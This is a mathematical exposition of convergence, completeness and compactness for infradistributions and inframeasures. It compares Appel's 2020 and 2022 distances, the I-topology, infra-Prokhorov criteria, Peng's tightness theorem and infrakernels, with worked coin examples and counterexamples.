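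The cut sets are compact, because their offsets lie in [0, b*] and their measures in a compact set. For compact sets Kₙ and K, Hausdorff convergence is equivalent to two statements that mention no metric:

- Every point of K is the limit of a sequence that takes one point from each Kₙ.
- If we take one point from each of infinitely many of the Kₙ, some subsequence of these points converges to a point of K.

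The KR distances from the two metrics on X give the same weak topology on non-negative measures. The cut sets therefore converge under the second metric too, and so do the closures of the sets of measures Pₙ, which are also compact.

We still have to restore the points above the cut. Given ε > 0, we choose finitely many measures in P such that every measure in P is within ε of one of them under the second metric. Each chosen measure occurs in H with some finite offset, and we take b* at least as large as all these offsets. Let (m, b) be a point of Hₙ with b > b*. For large n, m is within ε of some measure in P, which is within ε of a chosen measure m′. Since m′ occurs in H with offset at most b*, upper completion puts (m′, b) in H, so (m, b) is at most 2ε from H. The same reasoning shows that, for large n, points of H with b > b* are close to Hₙ.

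For the coin whose candidates are all probabilities of heads p > 0, with offsets 1/p − 1, cutting at offset 9 keeps the candidates with p ≥ 0.1. Each removed candidate is within 0.1 of a remaining one, and upper completion adds copies of that remaining candidate with every larger offset.

### The I-topology

In 2022 Appel defined a topology without using a metric on X at all. An inframeasure is a continuous map from the bounded continuous functions, with the strict topology, to the real numbers. The usual topology for a space of continuous maps is the compact-open topology. For inframeasures it is generated by the sets

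{ h : h(f) lies in O for every f in K },

where K is a strictly compact set of functions and O is an open set of numbers. Appel calls this the I-topology. If K contains a single function f, the condition restricts only the expectation of f. Larger sets K restrict infinitely many expectations at once. To accommodate the extra object with infinite expectations, O may also contain ∞.

The I-topology depends only on the open sets of X, which determine the continuous functions, the compact subsets of X and therefore the strictly compact sets of functions. The 2022 infra-KR distance induces this topology whichever complete metric we choose on X, so changing the metric may change the distance between two inframeasures but does not change which sequences converge.

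### Four forms of convergence

Appel's convergence theorem of 2022 says that the following are equivalent for inframeasures hₙ and h:

- hₙ(fₙ) tends to h(f) whenever fₙ converges strictly to f.
- hₙ converges to h uniformly on every strictly compact set of functions.
- hₙ converges to h in the I-topology.
- The 2022 infra-KR distance from hₙ to h tends to 0.

For the extra object, the last statement is replaced by "hₙ(0) tends to infinity". All other expectations then tend to infinity too, because hₙ(f) is at least hₙ(0) − ‖f‖.

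When the limit has finite expectations, there is a short proof. The second and third statements are equivalent by a standard fact about the compact-open topology. To show that the first implies the second, suppose convergence is not uniform on some compact set K. Then, along a subsequence, K contains functions fₙ for which hₙ(fₙ) and h(fₙ) differ by at least some fixed δ > 0. A further subsequence of the fₙ converges strictly to some f, and both hₙ(fₙ) and h(fₙ) tend to h(f) along it, which is a contradiction.

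We now assume uniform convergence on compact sets. To show that the 2022 distance tends to 0, we sort the payoff functions by size. Because all Lipschitz constants are at most 1, the expectations of f under hₙ and h differ by at most 2‖f‖ + |hₙ(0) − h(0)|, and the last term is eventually below 1. We fix a large number R.

- If ‖f‖ > R, dividing by ‖f‖² leaves at most 3/R.
- If ‖f‖ ≤ R but the Lipschitz constant of f exceeds R², dividing by that constant also leaves at most 3/R.
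- The remaining functions have norm at most R and Lipschitz constant at most R². By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem they form a strictly compact set, so hₙ converges to h uniformly on them.

For the 2020 distance, the proof breaks down at the first of these cases.

Finally, suppose the 2022 distance tends to 0, and let fₙ converge strictly to f. The distance controls the expectation of each bounded Lipschitz function, so hₙ(g) tends to h(g) for every such g. We can trap fₙ between two of them. Let Fⱼ be the supremum of fₙ over all n ≥ j. Strict convergence makes Fⱼ continuous and bounded, and Fⱼ decreases to f as j grows. The approximation used to show that distance 0 means equality, turned upside down, gives bounded Lipschitz functions that decrease to Fⱼ. Since h is strictly continuous, we can choose j and one of these functions, g, so that h(g) ≤ h(f) + ε. An analogous construction from below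 gives a bounded Lipschitz function g′ with h(g′) ≥ h(f) − ε. For all large n we have g′ ≤ fₙ ≤ g, and monotonicity gives

hₙ(g′) ≤ hₙ(fₙ) ≤ hₙ(g).

The outer terms tend to h(g′) and h(g), so hₙ(fₙ) eventually stays within 2ε of h(f).

The same argument proves Appel's Proposition 45 of December 2020, which states that convergence in the 2020 distance implies convergence of every expectation. Appel instead first finds compact almost-supports that work for the whole sequence and then exchanges two limits.

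### When pointwise convergence is enough

The trapping argument used only the convergence of hₙ(g) for each bounded Lipschitz function g separately, so pointwise convergence to an inframeasure is equivalent to all four statements above on every Polish space. The example min(f(1), f(0) + n) showed that this equivalence fails for the 2020 distance.

A pointwise limit of inframeasures need not be an inframeasure. If X is compact and the limits are finite, it always is, because concavity, monotonicity, the Lipschitz bound and h(0) ≥ 0 all pass to the limit. Strict continuity then follows from the Lipschitz bound.

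The shared Lipschitz bound also gives a direct proof that pointwise convergence suffices there. Let K be a compact set of functions, and choose finitely many functions g₁, …, gₖ such that every f in K is within ε of one of them. Then

|hₙ(f) − h(f)| ≤ |hₙ(gᵢ) − h(gᵢ)| + 2ε

for the nearest gᵢ. Once the finitely many expectations on the right have settled, the difference is small for all f in K at once.

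For a bounded function f on the natural numbers, let hₙ(f) be the minimum of f(0), …, f(n). The functional hₙ represents complete ignorance about which of the numbers 0, …, n will occur. Each hₙ is an inframeasure, and hₙ(f) tends to the infimum of f as n grows. But the infimum functional has no compact almost-support, so this pointwise limit is not an inframeasure.

Appel rules this out by requiring a shared almost-support. For every ε > 0 and every bound B, the same compact set must satisfy the 2022 almost-support condition for every hₙ. The limit then also satisfies the condition and is strictly continuous. The minima over f(0), …, f(n) have no shared almost-support, for the same reason that the infimum has no almost-support.

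Every sequence that is Cauchy in the 2022 distance has shared almost-supports. Requiring them separately from pointwise convergence, as Appel did in 2022, is therefore redundant when the limit is already known to be an inframeasure.

### Completeness of the 2022 distance

The completeness proof for the 2020 distance relied on the sets of measures Pₙ converging as a whole, including the measures with enormous offsets. Under the 2022 distance, those measures need not converge, so we instead use large losses to keep the remaining measures in a compact set.

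Suppose the metric on X is complete, and let hₙ be a Cauchy sequence in the 2022 distance. Fix an offset b*, a loss t and a distance δ. For some N, the expectations under every later hₙ are within ½ of those under h_N for all functions with norm at most t and Lipschitz constant at most t/δ. Let C be a compact almost-support of h_N for tolerance ½ and bound t. The bet that pays 0 on C and falls steadily to −t at distance δ from C has expectation at least −½ under h_N, and hence at least −1 under every later hₙ. As in the earlier step from almost-supports to minimal points, every point of these Hₙ with offset at most b* therefore has mass at most (b* + 1)/t at distance δ or more from C.

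Finitely many balls of radius 2δ cover everything within δ of C. We repeat the argument with ever smaller δ and ever larger t, each time adding compact sets for the finitely many terms before N. Since the metric on X is complete, the intersection of the remaining regions has compact closure. So for every ε > 0 there is one compact set outside which every measure with offset at most b*, from any of the Hₙ, has mass at most ε.

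For functions bounded by B, candidates with offsets far above 2B are never the worst case, so the sequence has shared almost-supports. These almost-supports extend the convergence of expectations from bounded Lipschitz functions to all bounded continuous functions, and they ensure that the limit is an inframeasure.

If payoffs must lie in [0, 1], these large losses are again unavailable. Appel found no replacement for them and left open whether inframeasures of this kind form a Polish space.

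Appel did settle two cases. They do if X is compact, and the cohomogeneous ones do on any Polish space. An infradistribution is cohomogeneous if its expectation changes linearly along every straight line that starts at the constant payoff 1.

### A countable dense set

The space of infradistributions also needs a countable dense subset to be Polish. For the 2020 distance, Appel builds one from finite sets of a-measures.

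The probability distributions on a Polish space have a countable dense subset. Combining its members with rational masses and offsets gives a countable dense set of a-measures, which has only countably many finite subsets. Each finite subset determines a convex, upper-complete set if we add all mixtures and then all larger offsets.

To approximate an infradistribution H to within ε, we first remove the part above an offset high enough that the upper completion of what remains differs from H by less than ε/2. The remaining part is compact, so finitely many balls of radius ε/4 cover it. We then choose one a-measure from the countable set in each ball. The mixtures of these a-measures, with larger offsets added, form a set within ε of H.

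This set must also be normalized. Appel discards the finite sets that are not, but enough of them remain if we choose the rational numbers as follows. The approximation needs a pair with offset 0 and a pair whose mass and offset add up to exactly 1, and no pair may have a sum below 1. H contains pairs of both kinds, so we can include them among the points to approximate. We keep the offset of the first pair and the sum of the second exact while moving the other numbers slightly. For all remaining pairs, we round masses and offsets up.

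The same construction works for the 2022 distance, without normalization and with masses of at most 1. Cutting at b* leaves the expectation of f unchanged if 2‖f‖ + h(0) < b*. Any other f has ‖f‖ ≥ (b* − h(0))/2 and contributes at most 2/‖f‖ to the distance, so the cut moves h by at most 4/(b* − h(0)).

Appel concludes in Proposition 49 that the infradistributions on a Polish space form a Polish space under the 2020 distance. By the 2022 theorem, the inframeasures on a Polish space, including the extra object, also form a Polish space with the I-topology. Both versions of the theory allow any Polish space as the set of outcomes, so a belief about which infradistribution is correct can itself be an infradistribution.

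### Describing the 2020 topology by open sets

In 2020, Appel also looked for a description of the topology that doesn't use the metric on X. The Vietoris topology is such a description for the non-empty compact subsets of a space. Each finite list of open sets O₁, …, Oₖ gives a basic open set, which consists of every non-empty compact set that lies inside the union of the Oᵢ and meets each of them. Hausdorff distance gives the same topology, whichever compatible metric we use on the space.

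Upper-complete sets do not fit this scheme. A compact set inside an open set is always a positive distance from the open set's complement, but an unbounded set may not be. Certainty that a coin is fair corresponds to the set of all pairs (fair coin, b) with b ≥ 0. Let O be the set of pairs (m, b) for which the KR distance from m to the fair coin is less than 1/(1 + b). O is open and contains every pair in the fair coin's set, but it narrows as b increases. The coin with bias ½ + 1/n, paired with an offset of n or more, lies outside O. In the Vietoris topology, these coins would therefore not converge to the fair one.

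Appel's infra-Vietoris topology uses only open sets Oᵢ with bounded offsets. A basic open set contains the infradistributions H with three properties:

- H lies inside the union of the upper completions of the Oᵢ.
- H meets each Oᵢ.
- The closure of the set of measures that occur in H lies inside the set of measures that occur in the Oᵢ.

With bounded offsets, upper completion extends each Oᵢ straight upwards, so no Oᵢ can narrow as O does. The condition on the closure excludes cases where the measures in H approach the edge of the permitted region as their offsets grow. For example, the coin with offsets 1/p − 1 approaches certainty of tails without containing it, and the Oᵢ must cover that limit too.

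Proposition 50 states that this topology agrees with the one from the 2020 distance. It is therefore finer than the I-topology. On the two-point space, the a-measures with offset below 1 and measure within ½ of the point mass at 1 define a neighbourhood that contains certainty of the point 1. This neighbourhood excludes min(f(1), f(0) + n) for every n, because that belief still includes the point mass at 0 with offset n.

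## Compact sets of infradistributions

Completeness guarantees a limit only for sequences whose beliefs get close to one another. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, even if the whole sequence does not converge.

The set of all beliefs of the form "the probability of heads lies in [a, b]" is compact. If heads and tails are at distance 1, the distance between [a, b] and [a′, b′] is the larger of |a − a′| and |b − b′|, under both infra-KR distances. The set is therefore a copy of the triangle 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1 in the plane, which is closed and bounded and hence compact. Finite approximations also illustrate the compactness. Rounding both endpoints to the nearest tenth moves a belief by at most 0.05, so 66 intervals approximate all the beliefs to within 0.05.

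If we leave out the intervals with a = b, the family is no longer compact, because [0.5, 0.5 + 1/n] converges to the fair coin. It still has compact closure, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to some infradistribution, perhaps outside the family. In general, compactness can also fail because the candidates' masses or offsets vary, or because there are infinitely many outcomes.

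### The 2020 criterion

Appel's Proposition 46 of December 2020 states that a set of infradistributions has compact closure under the 2020 distance exactly when it meets three conditions:

- The Lipschitz constants of its members have a common bound.
- For every ε > 0, one compact set is an almost-support with tolerance ε, in the 2020 sense, for every member.
- The set is b-uniform: for every ε > 0 there is an offset b* such that cutting any member at b* moves it by at most ε.

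Cutting a belief at b* means deleting every pair with an offset above b* and then applying upper completion to what is left.

A b-uniform family may contain beliefs whose minimal points have unbounded offsets. For each c > 0, let a belief about a coin have as candidates all probabilities of heads p > 0, each with offset c(1/p − 1). Cutting at b* keeps the candidates with p ≥ c/(c + b*) and moves the belief by exactly c/(c + b*). For c ≤ 1 this distance is at most 1/(1 + b*), so the beliefs with c ≤ 1 form a b-uniform family. The family of beliefs for all c > 0 is not b-uniform, since for any b* the belief with c = b* moves by ½.

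None of the three conditions follows from the other two, as the following families show.

**Unbounded masses.** On a finite space, take two probability distributions μ and ν and let hₙ(f) = min(μ(f), n·ν(f)) for n ≥ 1. Each hₙ is normalized. The whole space is a compact almost-support for every hₙ, and all the minimal points have offset 0, so cutting changes nothing. But hₙ has Lipschitz constant n. The constant function −1 has expectation hₙ(−1) = −n, so any two distinct hₙ are at least 1 apart and no subsequence converges.

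**Escaping mass.** On the natural numbers, let hₙ be certainty that the outcome is n. Every hₙ has Lipschitz constant 1 and minimal offset 0, but no finite set is an almost-support for all of them. Any two distinct hₙ are again at least 1 apart.

**Large offsets.** On the two points 0 and 1, let hₙ(f) = min(f(1), f(0) + n). The masses are all 1 and the space is finite. A mixture that gives the point 0 weight p has offset np, so cutting at b* < n keeps only the mixtures with p ≤ b*/n. The cut moves the belief by 1 − b*/n, which tends to 1 as n grows, so no single b* works for the whole family. By the earlier calculation with large bets, no subsequence converges in the 2020 distance.

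### Why the three conditions are enough

Take any sequence Hₙ from a set that meets the conditions. The first two conditions imply that the measures that occur in the Hₙ have bounded mass and form a tight set. By Prokhorov's theorem, these measures lie in one compact set M. *The Lévy-Prokhorov Metric* (Hirata, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem.

For each m = 1, 2, 3, …, b-uniformity provides an offset bₘ such that cutting at bₘ moves every Hₙ by at most 1/m. Appel then extracts a convergent subsequence in stages:

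- Start with m = 1. Before upper completion, each cut set is a non-empty closed subset of M × [0, b₁], which is compact.
- The non-empty closed subsets of a compact metric space themselves form a compact space under Hausdorff distance. The cut sets therefore converge along some subsequence. Upper completion never increases Hausdorff distance, so their completions converge too.
- Far enough along this subsequence, any two completed cut sets are within 1 of each other, and each is within 1 of the belief it came from. Any two of the beliefs are then within 3 of each other.
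- Repeat with m = 2 inside that subsequence, which brings the beliefs within 3/2 of one another, and so on with 3/m.

The diagonal sequence, which takes the mth term of the mth subsequence, is Cauchy, so it converges by completeness. The first step fails without b-uniformity, because no bounded range of offsets can describe all the beliefs to a given accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose a set of infradistributions has compact closure. Its Lipschitz constants are bounded because they vary continuously with the infradistribution. The measures in each infradistribution have compact closure, which also varies continuously with the infradistribution. The union of a compact family of compact sets is compact, so the measures in all the set's infradistributions together form a tight family. Tightness gives the shared almost-supports.

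Appel proves b-uniformity by contradiction. If it fails, then for some ε > 0 there is a sequence of members Hₙ where cutting Hₙ at offset n moves it by more than ε. Some subsequence converges to an infradistribution H. Choose b₀ so that cutting H at b₀ moves it by less than ε/3. For large n in the subsequence, Hₙ is within ε/3 of H, and the two cut sets are within ε/3 of each other. Cutting Hₙ at b₀ therefore moves it by less than ε. Cutting Hₙ at n ≥ b₀ removes no more and moves it no further, which contradicts the choice of Hₙ.

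### The 2022 criterion

In 2022 Appel replaced this result with his Infra-Prokhorov Theorem. Let H be a set of inframeasures h whose values h(0) have a common bound. Then H is compact in the I-topology exactly when it is closed and, for every ε > 0 and every bound B, a single compact set satisfies the 2022 almost-support condition for every h in H.

The conditions on Lipschitz constants and B-uniformity no longer need to be stated separately. The definition now requires Lipschitz constants to be at most 1, and the new distance makes B-uniformity automatic. As in the construction of a countable dense set, cutting h at b* moves it by at most 4/(b* − h(0)). If h(0) is bounded over the family, then for any given accuracy, a single b* works for all members.

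| Family | 2020 condition that fails | Compact closure, 2020 distance | Compact closure, I-topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin intervals [a, b] | None | Yes | Yes |
| min(μ(f), n·ν(f)) on a finite space | Lipschitz bound | No | Not inframeasures for n ≥ 2 |
| Certainty of n on the natural numbers | Shared almost-supports | No | No |
| min(f(1), f(0) + n) on two points | b-uniformity | No | Yes, with limit f(1) |

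The new criterion also applies to beliefs that the 2020 definition excludes. On the natural numbers, let h_c(f) be the infimum over n of f(n) + cn. For each bound on the bets, the finite set that worked for c = 1 works for every c ≥ 1, so the family of h_c with c ≥ 1 has compact closure. The closure adds only certainty of the number 0, which is the limit as c tends to infinity. If c may also tend to 0, the beliefs no longer share almost-supports, because h_c then tends to the infimum of f, which is not an inframeasure.

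When h(0) is unbounded on a set, the set can fail to be compact because it lacks the extra object with infinite expectations. Appel's Proposition 6 is therefore false as stated. It says that a set of inframeasures is compact exactly when, for every b, its members with h(0) ≤ b form a compact set. For a fixed outcome x, the inframeasures h(f) = f(x) + n for n = 1, 2, 3, … are a counterexample. Only finitely many of them have h(0) ≤ b for any given b, so each of these subsets is compact. But the sequence converges to the extra object, which is not in the set, so the whole set is not compact.

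The proposition is correct for sets that contain the extra object. In any open cover of such a set, one of the open sets contains the extra object, so for some n it also contains every inframeasure with h(0) > n. The remaining members of the original set have h(0) ≤ n, and finitely many of the open sets cover them by assumption.

### Beliefs about a compact space

If X is compact, it is an almost-support for every belief, so only masses and offsets can prevent compactness. Appel's Proposition 47 of 2020 identifies three classes that are compact under the 2020 distance:

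- The crisp infradistributions, whose minimal points all have mass 1 and offset 0.
- The cohomogeneous ones, whose minimal points all have mass and offset adding up to 1.
- The sharp ones. An infradistribution is sharp if its minimal points are all the probability distributions on one compact set C, so that h(f) is the minimum of f over C.

In all three classes the masses and offsets of minimal points are at most 1, so the three conditions hold. We must still show that each class is closed. A functional is crisp exactly when h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. It is cohomogeneous exactly when h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for every a ≥ 0. Limits preserve both equations because convergence in the 2020 distance implies convergence of each expectation.

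Appel uses a mass-transport argument to show that a limit of sharp beliefs cannot put probability outside the limit of the sets C. A shorter argument also gives the distance between the sharp beliefs for C and C′, which is the Hausdorff distance between C and C′, capped at 2. It cannot be larger, because the minimum of a test function changes by at most the distance between the sets. It reaches this value because, after exchanging C and C′ if necessary, some point x of C has a distance r from C′ equal to the Hausdorff distance. The test function min(d(x, y), 2) − 1 then has minimum −1 over C and min(r, 2) − 1 over C′. The space of sharp beliefs is thus a copy of the space of non-empty closed subsets of X, which is compact.

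Two wider classes are not compact even when X has two points. If we require all minimal offsets to be 0 but allow any masses, the class contains the functionals min(μ(f), n·ν(f)). If we require all masses to be 1 but allow any offsets, the class contains the large-offset family.

Appel (2022, Proposition 5) states that all inframeasures on a compact X, together with the extra object, form a compact space in the I-topology, so there is no need to select a class. This holds both for all bounded payoffs and for payoffs between 0 and 1. Compactness of X is also necessary, because the beliefs that are certain of a single outcome form a closed copy of X inside the space.

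Appel did not publish the proof, but there is a short one for normalized functionals. Let X be a compact metric space, and let hₙ be any sequence of functionals that are concave, monotone, normalized and 1-Lipschitz.

The space C(X) of continuous functions on X is separable, so we can again choose a dense sequence f₁, f₂, … in it. Since hₙ(0) = 0 and hₙ is 1-Lipschitz, every hₙ(fⱼ) lies between −‖fⱼ‖ and ‖fⱼ‖. The diagonal argument we used for measures then gives a subsequence along which hₙ(fⱼ) converges for every j.

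For an arbitrary f, pick fⱼ within ε of f. Then

|hₙ(f) − hₖ(f)| ≤ |hₙ(fⱼ) − hₖ(fⱼ)| + 2ε,

so hₙ(f) converges as well. On a compact space, such a pointwise limit is always an inframeasure, and here it is also normalized. Since pointwise convergence to an inframeasure is convergence in the 2022 distance, every sequence has a convergent subsequence, which proves compactness.

Without normalization, if hₙ(0) tends to infinity, the sequence converges to the extra object. Otherwise hₙ(0) is bounded along some subsequence, and the same argument applies to that subsequence.

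For the coin intervals, the diagonal argument needs only two functions, the bet on heads and the bet on tails. If their expectations a and 1 − b converge, then the expectation of every other function converges too.

### Extending the argument to Polish spaces

On a non-compact space, the bounded continuous functions are usually not separable under uniform convergence, so no countable list comes close to all of them. Shared almost-supports make closeness on a compact set sufficient. Suppose C is an almost-support of h for tolerance ε and bound B, and let f and g be bounded by B and differ by at most δ on C. Moving g towards f outside C, until the two differ by at most δ everywhere, changes h(g) by at most ε. Hence, much as in the proof that distance 0 means equality,

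|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ δ + ε.

For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, let Cₖ be a shared almost-support for tolerance 1/k and bound k. The space of continuous functions on Cₖ is separable, and each function in it extends to all of X without exceeding its bound. So we can list countably many continuous functions on X, bounded by k, that come arbitrarily close on Cₖ to every such function. The combined list for all k is countable. The diagonal argument makes the expectations of all the listed functions converge, and the inequality above extends this to every bounded continuous function. The limit has the same almost-supports, so it is an inframeasure. This proves that the 2022 condition is sufficient.

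We can prove that the condition is necessary by adapting the completeness proof for the 2022 distance. That proof used the almost-support of a single term of a Cauchy sequence, because that term approximated all later terms. In a compact set, finitely many members approximate all the others, so we use the union of their almost-supports instead, which is also compact.

Appel reports being able to prove the theorem only when every bounded payoff is allowed. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, the condition is still sufficient, because moving g towards f keeps it in that range, but it is no longer necessary. The earlier example on the real line, with densities that oscillate ever faster, is strictly continuous but has no almost-support, yet the set containing only this functional is compact.

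### Peng's criterion

Probability theorists had a similar compactness theorem more than a decade earlier. Peng (2010), in *Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT*, studies functionals E that are monotone and satisfy E[c] = c for every constant c. They don't have to be concave or convex. An important special case is the sublinear expectations, which also satisfy E[X + Y] ≤ E[X] + E[Y] and E[aX] = a·E[X] for a ≥ 0. The best-case expectation over a set of probability distributions is an example. Replacing E[X] with −E[−X] turns it into the worst-case expectation over the same set.

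Peng calls a sublinear expectation Ê tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set K satisfies Ê[1 outside K, 0 inside] < ε. A family of nonlinear expectations is tight if a single tight Ê dominates all its members, which means that

E[X] − E[Y] ≤ Ê[X − Y]

for every member E and all bounded continuous X and Y. The theorem states that every sequence from a tight family has a subsequence along which the expectation of each bounded continuous function converges. Peng proves it with a diagonal argument over functions that are dense on a growing sequence of compact sets, much like the one above. *A universal robust limit theorem for nonlinear Lévy processes under sublinear expectation* (2022) describes the result as a generalization of Prokhorov's theorem and gives another proof for sublinear expectations on Euclidean space.

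In terms of infradistributions, the theorem covers only candidates of mass 1. Taking Y = X + c and then exchanging X and Y in the domination condition gives E[X + c] = E[X] + c. An infradistribution satisfies this only if every minimal point has mass 1. The belief min(μ(f), ½ν(f) + ½) is cohomogeneous, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its value at the constant function 2 is 1.5 instead of 2. The theorem does allow arbitrary offsets. Sublinear expectations that come from compact sets of distributions correspond to crisp infradistributions, while dominated expectations can also correspond to beliefs with offsets.

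For infradistributions of mass 1, tightness in this sense is equivalent to having shared almost-supports of the 2020 kind. If Ê dominates h, then for every pair (m, b) in H, every f ≥ 0 and every t > 0,

t·m(f) ≤ b + h(0) − h(−tf) ≤ b + t·Ê[f].

Dividing by t and letting t grow gives m(f) ≤ Ê[f] for every offset b. So if Ê is tight, the set of all the measures is tight. Conversely, the best-case expectation over all the measures in the family dominates every member.

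Peng's theorem requires the stronger 2020 condition on almost-supports but gives the weaker 2022 kind of convergence. The large-offset family is tight, since the larger of X(0) and X(1) dominates it, and the theorem gives a subsequence that converges to f(1) without requiring b-uniformity. The infimum of f(n) + n is not tight, because every point mass occurs in it with a finite offset, but the 2022 criterion covers it.

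Peng uses the theorem to prove a central limit theorem for repeated observations whose mean is certainly 0 but whose variance is uncertain. Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n observations. The best-case expectation of (Sₙ/√n)² is the same for every n, so by Markov's inequality the beliefs about Sₙ/√n form a tight family, and some subsequence converges. Peng then shows that every such limit is the same belief, a counterpart of the normal distribution for uncertain variance, so the whole sequence converges. Earlier proofs relied on a deep estimate from partial differential equations.

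The large-offset family also has a natural origin in such limit theorems. Li and Hu (2025), in *Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations*, allow expectations that do not scale with the payoff. They find that if every observation keeps the same distribution, the limit depends on the expectation only through n·E[X/n] for large n, and scaling with the payoff returns. For infradistributions the reason is easy to see. We have

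n·h(f/n) = inf { m(f) + nb : (m, b) in H },

so the rescaling multiplies every offset by n. Applied to min(f(1), f(0) + 1), it gives exactly min(f(1), f(0) + n), and only the candidate with offset 0 survives in the limit. To obtain limits that do not scale with the payoff, Li and Hu let the distribution of the observations change with n, and they use Peng's theorem to extract a convergent subsequence.

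## Infradistributions that vary with a state or policy

Beliefs about the future often depend on a parameter, such as the present state of a machine or an agent's policy. An infrakernel is a function K that assigns to each point x of a Polish space X an infradistribution K(x) on a Polish space Y, subject to continuity conditions. It generalizes a Markov kernel, which assigns an ordinary probability distribution to each point.

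The conditions follow from how Appel combines beliefs. Suppose h is a belief about today's state x, K(x) is a belief about tomorrow's state y, and a bet pays f(x, y). For each fixed x, K(x) gives the bet a value, and h then evaluates the resulting function of x:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

Appel calls h ⋉ K the semidirect product. Since h is defined only on bounded continuous functions, the inner value must be bounded and continuous in x.

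### The conditions of December 2020

Appel's 2020 definition requires three things of K:

- The Lipschitz constants of all the K(x) have a common bound.
- For every bounded continuous f, K(xₙ)(f) tends to K(x)(f) whenever xₙ tends to x.
- For every compact set C in X and every ε > 0, one compact subset of Y is an almost-support with tolerance ε, in the 2020 sense, for every K(x) with x in C.

The bound on the Lipschitz constants keeps the inner value bounded. Convergence for each fixed f is not obviously enough for continuity, because the bet also changes with x. As xₙ tends to x, the functions f(xₙ, ·) converge to f(x, ·) uniformly on compact sets, but perhaps not on all of Y. Let λ bound the Lipschitz constants, and let D be a shared almost-support with tolerance ε for K(x) and all the K(xₙ). Then

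|K(xₙ)(f(xₙ, ·)) − K(x)(f(x, ·))| ≤ λ · max over D of |f(xₙ, ·) − f(x, ·)| + 2ε‖f‖ + |K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)) − K(x)(f(x, ·))|.

The first and last terms tend to 0, and ε can be as small as we like.

Markov kernels automatically have shared almost-supports, because a weakly convergent sequence of distributions is tight, but infradistributions in the 2020 sense need not have them. For example, let X consist of 0 and the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and let the outcomes be the natural numbers. Define K(0)(f) = f(0) and K(1/n)(f) = min(f(0), f(n) + n). For any f, the outcome n is not the worst case when n exceeds 2‖f‖, so K(1/n)(f) tends to K(0)(f). But K(1/n) includes the point mass at n, and these point masses are not tight.

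### Infrakernels as continuous functions

Appel's Proposition 48 almost reduces the three conditions to one. It states that K is an infrakernel whose values on each compact set C form a b-uniform family if and only if K is bounded and continuous under the 2020 distance. "Bounded" here means that |K(x)(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖) has a common bound over all x and f.

Suppose first that K is bounded and continuous. The values of each K(x) on large certain losses determine its Lipschitz constant, as in the completeness proof for the 2020 distance, so the bound on K bounds these constants. Convergence in the 2020 distance implies convergence of each expectation. Since K is continuous, it maps compact sets to compact sets, and the 2020 compactness criterion then gives shared almost-supports and b-uniformity for each compact image.

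For the converse, let xₙ tend to x. The points xₙ together with x form a compact set, so by the same criterion every subsequence of K(xₙ) has a further subsequence that converges to some infradistribution. That limit has the same expectations as K(x), so it equals K(x). Hence the whole sequence converges to K(x).

The proposition is false without b-uniformity, as the large-offset family on two points shows. If K(0)(f) = f(1) and K(1/n)(f) = min(f(1), f(0) + n), then K satisfies all three conditions but is not continuous under the 2020 distance. Appel suspected in 2020 that a different metric would make the extra condition unnecessary, but expected that metric to complicate other conditions, and suggested adding b-uniformity to the definition instead.

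The 2022 distance does remove it. Appel states in Proposition 7 of 2022 that K is bounded and continuous in the I-topology exactly when K is bounded, K(xₙ)(f) tends to K(x)(f) for every f, and the values of K on each compact set share almost-supports of the 2022 kind. "Bounded" now means only that the numbers K(x)(0) have a common bound, since the definition already limits the Lipschitz constants to 1. Both examples above are continuous in this sense.

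Even the condition on almost-supports is redundant, because pointwise convergence to an inframeasure already implies convergence in the I-topology. K is therefore continuous if K(x)(f) is continuous in x for each f. By the 2022 criterion, compact sets of inframeasures then share almost-supports.

### Half of continuity

Some useful maps satisfy only half of this condition. K is lower semicontinuous if, whenever xₙ tends to x,

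lim inf K(xₙ)(f) ≥ K(x)(f) for every f.

Lower semicontinuity allows the value at x to be lower than the values nearby, but not to exceed their limit. For instance, a coin might be certain to land heads for every x > 0 and have an entirely unknown bias at x = 0. Every bet is then worth at least as much near 0 as at 0, so lower semicontinuity holds. If we swap the two beliefs, it fails, because a bet on heads is worth 0 near 0 and 1 at 0.

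The matching topology on inframeasures is the Scott topology, for the order in which h lies below h′ if h(f) ≤ h′(f) for every f. Larger sets of a-measures are lower in this order. Appel shows that the sets

{ h : h(f) > c for every f in F },

where F is a strictly compact set of functions and c is a number, generate this topology. The I-topology can also restrict expectations from above, but the Scott topology restricts them only from below. Every Scott-open set that contains the interval [0.2, 0.7] for a coin's probability of heads therefore also contains [0.2, 0.5]. Limits are not unique either. The constant sequence [0.2, 0.5] converges to [0.2, 0.5], to [0.2, 0.7] and to [0, 1].

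The one-sided distance from h to h′, which counts only the functions on which h has the lower expectation, measures closeness in the Scott topology. Using it, Appel gives several equivalent descriptions of lower semicontinuity. If every K(x) has finite expectations, the following are equivalent:

- K is continuous in the Scott topology.
- The one-sided distance from K(xₙ) to K(x) tends to 0 whenever xₙ tends to x.
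- lim inf K(xₙ)(fₙ) ≥ K(x)(f) whenever xₙ tends to x and fₙ converges strictly to f.
- K is lower semicontinuous, and for every compact set C and every number b*, the K(x) with x in C and K(x)(0) ≤ b* share almost-supports.
- K has a closed graph, and the same almost-supports exist.

A closed graph means that if xₙ tends to x, and points (mₙ, bₙ) of K(xₙ) converge to (m, b), then (m, b) belongs to K(x). The set K(x) may be much larger than the sets K(xₙ), but it must contain every such limit.

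Lower semicontinuity of x ↦ K(x)(f) for every f implies that K has a closed graph. If xₙ → x and (mₙ, bₙ) → (m, b), with each (mₙ, bₙ) in K(xₙ), then mₙ(f) + bₙ ≥ K(xₙ)(f) for every f. The left side converges to m(f) + b, so lower semicontinuity gives m(f) + b ≥ K(x)(f). By duality, (m, b) therefore belongs to K(x).

For the other direction, suppose K(xₙ)(fₙ) approaches a finite number below K(x)(f) along some subsequence. Choose points (mₙ, bₙ) of K(xₙ) that nearly attain these expectations. Their offsets are bounded, and the shared almost-supports make their measures tight, so some subsequence converges to a point (m, b). Because the graph is closed, (m, b) is in K(x), but m(f) + b is less than K(x)(f), which is impossible.

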